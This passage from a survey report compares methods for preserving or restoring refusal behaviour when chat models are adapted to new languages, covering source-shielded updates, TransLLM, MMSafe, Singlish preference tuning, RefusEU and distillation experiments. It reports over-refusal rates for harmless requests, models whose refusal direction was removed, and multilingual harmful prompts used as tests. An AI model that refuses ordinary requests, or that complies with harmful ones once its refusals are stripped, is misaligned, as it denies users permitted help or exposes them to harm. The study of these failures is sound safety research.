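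### Source-shielded updates: freezing what English uses most

Li and Lee chose which parts of the model to freeze by position or type. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead measured which weights matter most to the chat model's existing abilities and froze those before continued pretraining, a method they call source-shielded updates.

They run 500 English instruction examples through the parent and record how strongly each input to a weight matrix responds. If θᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall strength of input j across the examples, the weight's importance is

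sᵢⱼ = |θᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

The importance of column j of the matrix is the sum of these scores over all the weights attached to input j, Sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢⱼ. Suppose one column has the weights 0.5 and −0.3 and an input strength of 10, while another has the weights 0.9 and 0.7 and an input strength of 2. The first column scores 8 and the second 3.2, so the first is more important although its weights are smaller. The method freezes the highest-scoring half of the columns in each matrix and trains the rest on the new language.

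The table adds the results of freezing to the averages already given for OLMo 2, over the same five languages and English tests.

| Model | 7B: safety | 7B: IFEval | 13B: safety | 13B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent chat model | 85.1 | 67.5 | 82.1 | 76.3 |
| All weights trained | 79.7 | 45.6 | 73.7 | 44.8 |
| Random half of the columns frozen | 83.5 | 60.8 | 78.3 | 63.0 |
| Most important half frozen | 85.0 | 66.9 | 80.5 | 73.0 |

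The 7B model kept practically all of its English safety score, and the 13B model lost 1.6 points, compared with 8.4 under full training. But freezing a random half of the columns gave about 70% of the improvement over full training on both safety and IFEval. Most of the protection therefore comes from training less of the model, and the rest comes from using importance scores to choose which columns to freeze.

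Unlike freezing layers, as Li and Lee did, this method worked about as well in the new languages as full training, which updates all the weights. The 7B model's average score on a reading test in those languages rose from 33.4 to 40.3, compared with 39.3 with full training. The 13B model reached 48.6, compared with 49.2. Translation into the new languages was slightly better than with full training for both models.

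In tests with Igbo, English abilities generally improved as the frozen share of parameters rose, but Igbo exam scores dropped sharply once that share passed 37.5%. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest freezing at least 60% if English matters more and less than 40% if the new language does.

The 500 examples came from OLMo 2's own instruction data, which most companies would not publish for their models. The public Alpaca dataset worked about as well: the safety score after Igbo training was 84.9, compared with 85.1 for the original data. Cutting the sample to 128 examples also made little difference.

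Models trained with source-shielded updates also mixed languages less often than models trained with a method that freezes components at random. In the 7B models, mixing affected 1.0% of replies with source-shielded updates and 6.4% with random freezing. For example, when asked in English how to care for a wooden table, a model trained with random freezing gave instructions that switched between English and Igbo within a sentence.

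All of the safety tests were in English, and English activity also determined which columns were frozen. Freezing those columns might help refusal in Igbo, since Miao and colleagues found that refusal in other languages relies on pathways shared with English. But DIPLomA kept its parent model's full English safety score and still gave safe replies to only about half of the harmful Basque prompts, so a good English score is weak evidence of safety in the adapted language.

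### TransLLM: answering in English and translating

TransLLM lets the model refuse in English, the language in which it learned to refuse. Given a Thai request, the model translates it into English, answers in English and then translates the answer into Thai. Special markers separate the three parts so that software can extract the Thai answer. If someone asks in Thai for a message to trick a woman out of her bank PIN, the model should translate the request, refuse it in English and translate the refusal into Thai.

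The parent needed several rounds of training to do this. After the 11 billion tokens of Thai text, Geng and colleagues trained it on a million pairs of parallel English and Thai sentences, mixed with a million English documents. The final round used requests from Alpaca with answers from the original Llama 2 chat model. Some examples were entirely in English, to recover the parent's chat ability, and others showed the full sequence from Thai request to Thai answer.

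Human raters then judged the replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, in a Thai translation.

| Model and test language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat model, English | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% |
| TransLLM, Thai | 2.69% | 94.61% | 2.69% |
| TransLLM trained on GPT-4's answers, Thai | 31.15% | 63.46% | 5.38% |
| GPT-4 (2023 version), Thai | 10.38% | 85.96% | 3.66% |

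TransLLM refused in Thai almost as often as its parent model did in English. The table omits the parent's refusal rate in Thai and the adapted model's in English, so it has only two of the four rates needed to measure what the adaptation changed. Geng and colleagues later adapted Llama 3 and 3.1 to other languages but reported human-rated safety only for Llama 2 in Thai.

The model trained on GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca requests complied with harmful Thai requests more than eleven times as often as the one trained on its parent model's answers, even though GPT-4 itself complied with only 0.96% of the same harmful requests in English.

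Geng and colleagues attribute this to LoRA, which froze the parent model's weights and stored what the model learned about Thai in small added matrices. The model can reproduce the parent's own English answers just by reducing the contribution of the added matrices. GPT-4's answers differ from anything the parent would write, so the added matrices have to learn them, which takes the model further from its original behaviour.

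Their measurements fit this account. They calculated the average probability that each model gave to the original Llama 2's answers. It was 0.236 for Llama 2 itself and fell to 0.167 after the continued pretraining. It recovered to 0.235 after training on Llama 2's answers, but only to 0.197 after training on GPT-4's. In the final model, the added matrices changed the last layer's hidden states much less for English answers than for Thai ones.

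The content of the answers may matter as well. Alpaca probably includes some borderline requests that a cautious model like Llama 2 would decline or answer with a warning. If GPT-4 answered them without a warning, its data would train the model to comply, much as ordinary instruction data can. Counting the refusals in the two sets of answers would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, a developer can generate the parent model's own answers with little compute and without access to its unpublished training data.

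TransLLM's main drawback is that it translates at run time. Suppose a request takes 40 tokens and its answer 300 tokens in either language. A model that answers directly writes 300 tokens, while TransLLM writes 640: 40 to translate the request, 300 to answer it, and 300 to translate the answer into Thai. The user pays for more than twice as much output and waits for 340 tokens before the first Thai word appears.

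The model wrote good Thai for its size and time. In a Thai version of MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, its opening answers beat those of a chat vector model on 79% of questions and lost on 12.5%. It lost to GPT-4 more often than it won. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't handle questions about features of the language itself. For example, a request for a Thai rhyme makes little sense after translation into English. Translation could also hide a danger if the English version of a slang term sounds harmless. Some languages also lack the parallel text needed to train the translation step.

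### MMSafe: filtering the training data

A developer can also change the training data instead of the training method. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song and colleagues, September 2026) describes MMSafe, a filter for multilingual instruction-tuning data that looks for harmless-seeming examples likely to weaken refusal.

The filter first finds the layers that matter for safety. It slightly strengthens and then slightly weakens one layer at a time, counting after each change how many of 2,000 harmful requests in each of 18 languages get a safe response. A large difference between the two counts marks the layer as sensitive. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 was sensitive in many languages, while layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean. MMSafe therefore uses one layer for all languages and a few more for each language.

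At each of these layers, the filter averages the hidden states for known safe question-and-answer pairs, and separately for known unsafe ones. It then compares each candidate training example x with the two averages:

s(x) = similarity to the unsafe average − similarity to the safe average

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. MMSafe adds the shared layer's score to the average score from the language's own layers. The developer then trains on the 20% of examples with the lowest totals.

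Li and colleagues tested this on the Aya Dataset, which has 204,000 examples in 65 languages, and on the part of the Nemotron-Safety-Guard safety dataset that its makers had labelled safe. The table gives the number of harmful responses after tuning divided by the number after tuning on a random 20% of the same data pool, averaged over three multilingual safety tests.

| Model | Aya Dataset | Nemotron-Safety-Guard |
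|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 19% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 31% |

The paper's headline figure of a 60% reduction in harmful responses combines the two pools. The reduction for the Aya Dataset alone is about 39%, which is the better guide for a regional developer because Aya is a general instruction collection. The other pool comes from data for training safety classifiers. Its lowest-scoring examples may include many refusals, in which case the filter would in effect be selecting new safety training data.

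Filtering the data also doesn't necessarily preserve the parent model's refusals. The main comparison covers different ways of choosing the data but not the models before tuning, so a developer can't tell from it how much of the original safety survived. Using several layers also helped less than the title might suggest. An earlier filter that uses a single layer did about as well on Llama 3.1 8B and only moderately worse on the other three models.

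It is uncertain how much language ability is lost by discarding 80% of the data. After tuning on the selected Aya examples, all four models did slightly better on two multilingual tests of understanding, but Li and colleagues compared them with the untuned models, not with models tuned on all the data. The highest-scoring examples often involved invented stories of crime, disaster or violence, many of them harmless. A filter that removes them might also remove much of a country's fiction and news.

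MMSafe has less information about smaller languages. If a language is not among its 18, MMSafe uses only the shared layer, and Li and colleagues warn that the reference examples may not represent such a language well.

### What each method needs

Developers whose parent model has no public base version can't use the chat vector or DIPLomA. Because the methods act at different stages, developers could combine some of them. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest adding model merging or some of the original training data to source-shielded updates, but leave this to future research.

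The table lists only needs beyond ordinary adaptation. None of the methods removes the need for text or instructions in the new language.

| Method | Parent's base version | Safety data | Extra computation at run time | Safety results outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat vector | Needed | None | None | Toxicity and unsafe replies in Chinese |
| DIPLomA | Needed | None | None | Safe replies in Basque, Welsh and Swahili |
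| RESTA | Not needed | 100 harmful questions with harmful answers | None | Harmful answers in Chinese and Vietnamese |
| InstructionCP | Not needed | None | None | Toxicity in Chinese |
| Source-shielded updates | Not needed | None, but 128 to 500 general English instructions | None | None |
| TransLLM | Not needed | None | An English request and answer before every reply | Compliance and refusal in Thai |
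| MMSafe | Not needed | 36,000 harmful requests and 28,800 labelled question-and-answer pairs | None | Harmful responses on three multilingual tests |

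## How have regional developers re-aligned their models?

The published accounts of SeaLLMs and SEA-LION give little detail about refusal training. The SeaLLMs developers prepared their own safety examples, while AI Singapore has largely left safety training to users of its SEA-LION models. Most of the detailed evidence comes from academic experiments, only one of which started from a released regional model. Three of the experiments sharply reduced harmful answers. In a fourth, researchers trained three models on a stronger model's replies to harmful prompts, and two became clearly less safe.

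### What the developers describe

For SeaLLMs 3, Zhang and colleagues mixed safety examples into the ordinary instruction data and did not describe a separate safety stage. Native speakers wrote seed questions and lists of topics for the instruction data as a whole, then checked, filtered and edited further examples generated by language models. The researchers also translated some English data, but kept the languages fairly balanced because early experiments with mostly English data had given poor results. They trained the model first on a large volume of examples and then on a smaller, better set.

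This is the most deliberate effort described for any of these models, but another developer could not copy it because the description of the data omits the number of safety examples and the share that came from translation. The team started from a base model, so there is also no earlier refusal rate to compare with.

The SEA-LION v3 paper describes much more post-training but doesn't mention safety data. The first round of instruction tuning used about 9.5 million examples, mostly in English and centred on reasoning, mathematics and code. After the second round and some merging, Ng and colleagues used SimPO, a form of preference tuning, in a step they call helpfulness and preference alignment.

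The developers judged preference tuning mainly by how well the model held a conversation. The Llama version's score for Indonesian conversation rose from 56.4 to 68.2, but its average over the whole Southeast Asian test suite fell from 58.0 to 51.3. Merging the tuned model with an earlier version and with Llama's original chat model raised the average to 61.8. The developers write that preference tuning encourages "longer, more helpful and sensitive responses". More sensitive responses might include more refusals, but none of these scores measures refusals.

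Several generations of SEA-LION have lacked safety training. Researchers at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, describe version 2.1 as lacking explicit safety alignment. AI Singapore later merged that model into the Llama version of v3. In the 2026 model card for the Qwen-based v4.5, AI Singapore still tells users to do their own safety tuning. This looks like a deliberate division of labour, in which AI Singapore provides the language ability and deployers are responsible for safety. That may work for a bank with its own engineers, but a small company that downloads the model for a Thai chatbot may be unable to do the tuning.

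Sherkala and Typhoon 2 received safety training from their developers, but the Swallow team's published recipe for Japanese does little to ensure that models refuse harmful requests.

### Preference tuning with one refusal

Preference tuning uses bad answers as well as the good ones that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) relies on. Suppose x is the Thai request for a message that tricks a woman out of her bank PIN, y₁ is a refusal and y₂ is the message itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before the tuning, π₀, and minimises

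loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference in the brackets. At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the refusal four times as likely as before and the scam message half as likely. The difference is now log 4 − log 0.5, or about 2.08, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.59. Training continues to widen this difference over thousands of pairs.

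DPO needs two answers to the same request. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only one answer and a label saying whether it is good or bad. If r is log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), it tries to maximise

σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer, and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one

where z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its frozen copy. This is convenient for smaller languages, where a developer may have some refusals and some ordinary answers but few matched pairs. A harmless request with one normal answer can go straight into the training data.

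### SFT, DPO and KTO in Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, the GovTech researchers (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on SEA-LION v2.1, an 8B model derived from Llama 3, to try to make it safer in Singlish. Singlish is Singapore's English-based creole, which draws on Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages.

The researchers took harmful and harmless posts from a local web forum and Singaporean sections of Reddit, and used templates to turn them into requests. GPT-4o wrote the refusals with the help of a list of offensive Singlish terms. SEA-LION generated the bad answers to harmful requests and the good answers to harmless ones. The researchers trained each model on 25,000 examples with LoRA, then tested it on another 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless requests. They used one classifier to detect refusals and another, built for Singlish, to detect toxic replies.

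| Model | Harmful requests refused | Toxic replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 47.0% | 0.6% |
| SEA-LION v2.1, before tuning | 9.3% | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 98.5% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 76.5% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4% | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful requests only | 99.3% | 8.4% | 30.6% |

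SFT alone raised refusals of harmful requests from 9.3% to 98.5%, though the model also refused about 1% of harmless ones. Adding KTO raised refusals of harmful requests by another percentage point. On ToxiGen, toxic replies fell from 19.5% to 9.8% after SFT and to 5.9% after KTO.

The last row of the table suggests that the data matter more than the algorithm, although Lim and colleagues conclude that KTO is better than DPO. Their DPO runs used only harmful requests, for which refusal was always the better answer, so a model could do well by refusing everything. Training with KTO on the same harmful requests led to slightly more over-refusal than DPO did (30.6% against 24.0%). KTO did well only when it also had harmless requests to learn from. A developer could give DPO the same information by adding harmless requests, with a helpful answer marked as preferred and an unnecessary refusal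 as rejected.

The abstract gives a 99% reduction in Singlish toxicity, but in the results toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% looks more like the refusal rate.

Some of the remaining toxicity may be measurement error. The best model refused 99.6% of harmful requests and gave toxic replies to 8.7%, so at least 8.3% of its replies were counted as both refusals and toxic. The toxicity classifier may be flagging refusals that repeat an offensive word.

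In the first two rows, Llama 3 8B refused only 15.6% of the same requests, so most of SEA-LION's weakness was probably there before the adaptation. However, the paper's label doesn't specify whether this is Llama's chat version, and the test has no standard English version for comparison.

The training lowered the model's average score on a set of general English tests by about 3%. The test requests came from the same forums and templates as the training data, so refusal would probably be less than 99% reliable in a real Singlish conversation. Lim and colleagues present their method as ready for industry, but AI Singapore's warning on v4.5 suggests that such training has not become a standard part of SEA-LION.

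### RefusEU: is refusal training in English enough?

A developer with little safety data in the adapted language might hope that refusals learned in English will carry over to it. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this in twelve European languages. Two of the three researchers work at NASK, a Polish national research institute.

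Researchers first built a dataset called RefusEU. A language model wrote harmful questions directly in each language, covering 14 categories and ten styles, such as youth slang. The researchers kept only the questions that two safety classifiers both marked as harmful. Llama 3.1 70B, told to refuse, then wrote the preferred answer to each question, and a copy of the model with its refusal behaviour removed wrote the rejected one. This produced over 4,000 pairs per language, of which the researchers used 2,889 for training. They checked 1,200 examples by hand and found that every preferred answer was a valid refusal.

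The experiment applied refusal training to versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with the refusal direction permanently removed, rather than to models adapted to a new language. It therefore shows how well refusal training spreads between languages when a model has lost its refusals but kept its language ability. An adapted model may have changed in many other ways.

The table shows the average share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer. The well-resourced group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The other group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The paper calls these six languages low-resource, although they have far more text online than Hausa or Igbo.

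| Training data for DPO | Pairs | 8B: well-resourced | 8B: less-resourced | 70B: well-resourced | 70B: less-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | – | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| None (refusal removed) | – | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six well-resourced languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
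| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough, and the results for the 70B model support this. After training on English refusals, the model was about twice as unsafe as the original Llama in the less-resourced languages, but training on data in all twelve languages made it safer than the original. In Slovenian, it gave harmful answers to 19.8% of questions after English training and 1.5% after training in all twelve languages. Some of that difference could come from the amount of data, because the full set has twelve times as many pairs.

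The 8B model's results do not support the conclusion. The model was safer on average after training on English data than on the full set, although the paper's text reports the full set as best for both sizes. The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, always with the same number of pairs. In seven of the other eleven languages, the model gave harmful answers less often after training in English than after training in the test language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

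One reason may be that the small model had begun to answer in English. After English-only training, the share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Answering in English could make the model look safer, but it is little use to a developer who needs replies in Slovak.

RefusEU also contains only harmful questions, and the preferred answer is always a refusal. DPO on similar data made the Singlish model refuse 69% of harmless requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues found little change in scores on a multilingual exam, but that exam doesn't test whether a model will answer an innocent question about poisons or fraud. Anyone who uses the dataset should add harmless requests and measure over-refusal.

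### Templates in 44 languages

Well-aligned models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. To avoid this, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, use a language model to find the words that make an English prompt harmful and replace them with a labelled gap. The model then translates the remaining, harmless text and fills the gap in the new language.

A developer can fill the same template in different ways to get matched harmful and harmless requests, which RefusEU lacks. For example, "Write a text message that persuades an elderly woman to ___" is harmful if the gap becomes "send her bank PIN" and harmless if it becomes "come to lunch on Sunday". A third kind of filling refers to something local, such as a particular Thai bank.

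Researchers at ETH Zurich turned 2,500 English prompts into a dataset in 44 languages and used 2,000 of the originals for training. They first fine-tuned models on about 208,000 refusals and 201,000 answers to harmless requests, mixed with a much larger set of general instructions. For two of the models, they used a smaller sample with the same proportions. They then applied DPO to pairs of each model's own answers. For Apertus, one of the models, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs taught it to prefer a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal.

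None of the models in the table is a regional adaptation. Apertus and Olmo are open models that their developers trained from scratch, and Llama 3.1 8B is Meta's own chat model. The test uses harmful and harmless requests in 60 languages, made by the same method from 200 other English prompts.

| Chat model | Stage | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
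| Apertus 8B | Before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3 |
| | After SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3 |
| | After DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0 |
| | After SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6 |
| | After DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0 |
| | After SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9 |
| | After DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5 |

Harmful answers became much rarer in all three models. Fine-tuning alone made the models refuse more harmless requests. DPO then reversed most of that increase in Llama and brought Apertus below its rate before fine-tuning, but Olmo still refused a fifth of the harmless requests. The training also worked on the base version of Apertus, which ended with 1.5% harmful answers. This result is useful to developers who adapt a base model and have no chat behaviour to preserve.

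The loss in mathematics is large, at 12 points for Apertus and more than 15 for Llama. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instructions in the mix caused it, rather than the refusals. If so, a developer with better instruction data could avoid some of the loss.

### Languages left out of the training

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were not in the training data. Harmful answers fell almost as much in these languages as in the others. For Llama, the rate fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in the languages left out of training and from 16.0% to 2.0% in the training languages, excluding English. A developer may therefore not need refusal examples in every language a model serves.

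Some languages did worse than the averages suggest. Apertus's rate of harmful answers fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, both of which were left out of training. Olmo's rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, even though Amharic was a training language. The untuned Olmo may have written Amharic too badly to give harmful answers, and the training may have improved its Amharic more than its refusals.

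Llama's rate of harmful answers in Amharic fell from 25.0% to 0.0% on prompts with local references, and from 15.3% to 3.6% on the larger set of translated prompts. The second result is the better guide to its overall safety in Amharic. These rates don't directly measure how often Llama refused.

Over-refusal also spread to new languages. Llama's average refusal rate for harmless requests, calculated from the published figures, barely changed in the training languages (4.6% before and 4.8% after) but rose from 4.0% to 6.8% in the sixteen others. In Welsh, it rose from 2.9% to 13.3%. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, because some prompts labelled "harmless" may not be. When people who knew the languages checked a sample, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

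The test prompts come from the same process as the training prompts, which probably makes the trained models look safer than they would on other prompts. On MultiJail, an older set of harmful prompts made by other researchers, Llama had less room to improve, and its harmful answers fell from 3.3% to 0.9% across nine languages. A public version of Llama trained on RefusEU gave harmful answers to 0.0% of the MultiJail prompts. Because MultiJail has no harmless prompts, this could mean either that the model is very safe or that it refuses nearly anything.

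### When a stronger model's answers made students less safe

The refusals in all three projects came at least partly from a larger model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler version of this approach in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, and it failed.

Researchers sent about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and treated its replies as the correct answers. They then used LoRA to train three smaller chat models on these prompts and replies, and tested the smaller models on MultiJail, with GPT-4o as judge. On the same test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts.

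| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma gave four times as many unsafe answers. Runs with different random seeds confirmed the safety losses in Gemma and Qwen, but the small rise in unsafe answers in Llama could easily be chance. Unsafe answers also rose by 7 to 8 points in the larger students, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 2 13B. Training all of Gemma 2's weights did almost as much damage as training LoRA adapters.

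Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce each other. The first is that many of the teacher's replies were what they call "boundary" replies rather than plain refusals. These are safe but close to harmful material, such as careful discussions of violent history or cautious participation in a risky role-play. An automatic judge classed 33% of the replies as boundary replies and 57% as simple refusals. A student that copies boundary replies may learn to engage with the request without learning where the teacher would stop.

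The second cause they propose is that students may amplify the teacher's occasional failures. The third, which they consider the most important, is catastrophic forgetting, in which the student imitates the surface of the teacher's answers and loses some of its earlier safety training. As evidence, they cite a fall in all three students' scores on school mathematics.

The evidence is strongest for the first cause. When trained without the boundary replies, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally, and Gemma's safety loss shrank by more than half. Gemma was still less safe than before training, so something else also contributed. Filtering also made the dataset smaller, and there was no comparison with a random sample of the same size to show how much that mattered.

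Forgetting seems less likely to be the main cause. After training on simple refusals, the students' mathematics scores were still well below their starting levels, even in the two models that had become safer. A model can evidently forget some mathematics without becoming less safe. The researchers did not test the second cause separately.

Better language ability may have contributed to the rise in unsafe replies in some languages. Before training, 87% of Qwen's replies to Swahili prompts were invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). Although the training data contained no Swahili, invalid replies became about 10% less common after training, and unsafe ones rose by a similar amount. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with slightly fewer unsafe replies in Swahili and Javanese.

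A regional developer can still use a stronger model to write refusals, but has to check them. RefusEU includes only refusals that two classifiers judged safe, and Neuwinger and colleagues also checked their generated answers. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues used all of o1-mini's replies in their main experiment. In Geng and colleagues' Thai experiments, training on GPT-4's answers left the model far less safe than training on its parent model's answers, which is another reason for caution.

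The choice of requests may also matter. Lim et al. and Neuwinger et al. included many harmless requests with normal answers, so their models could learn which requests to refuse. The prompts for o1-mini came entirely from a safety benchmark. Adding ordinary requests might have helped Gemma keep distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer, but the experiment did not test this.
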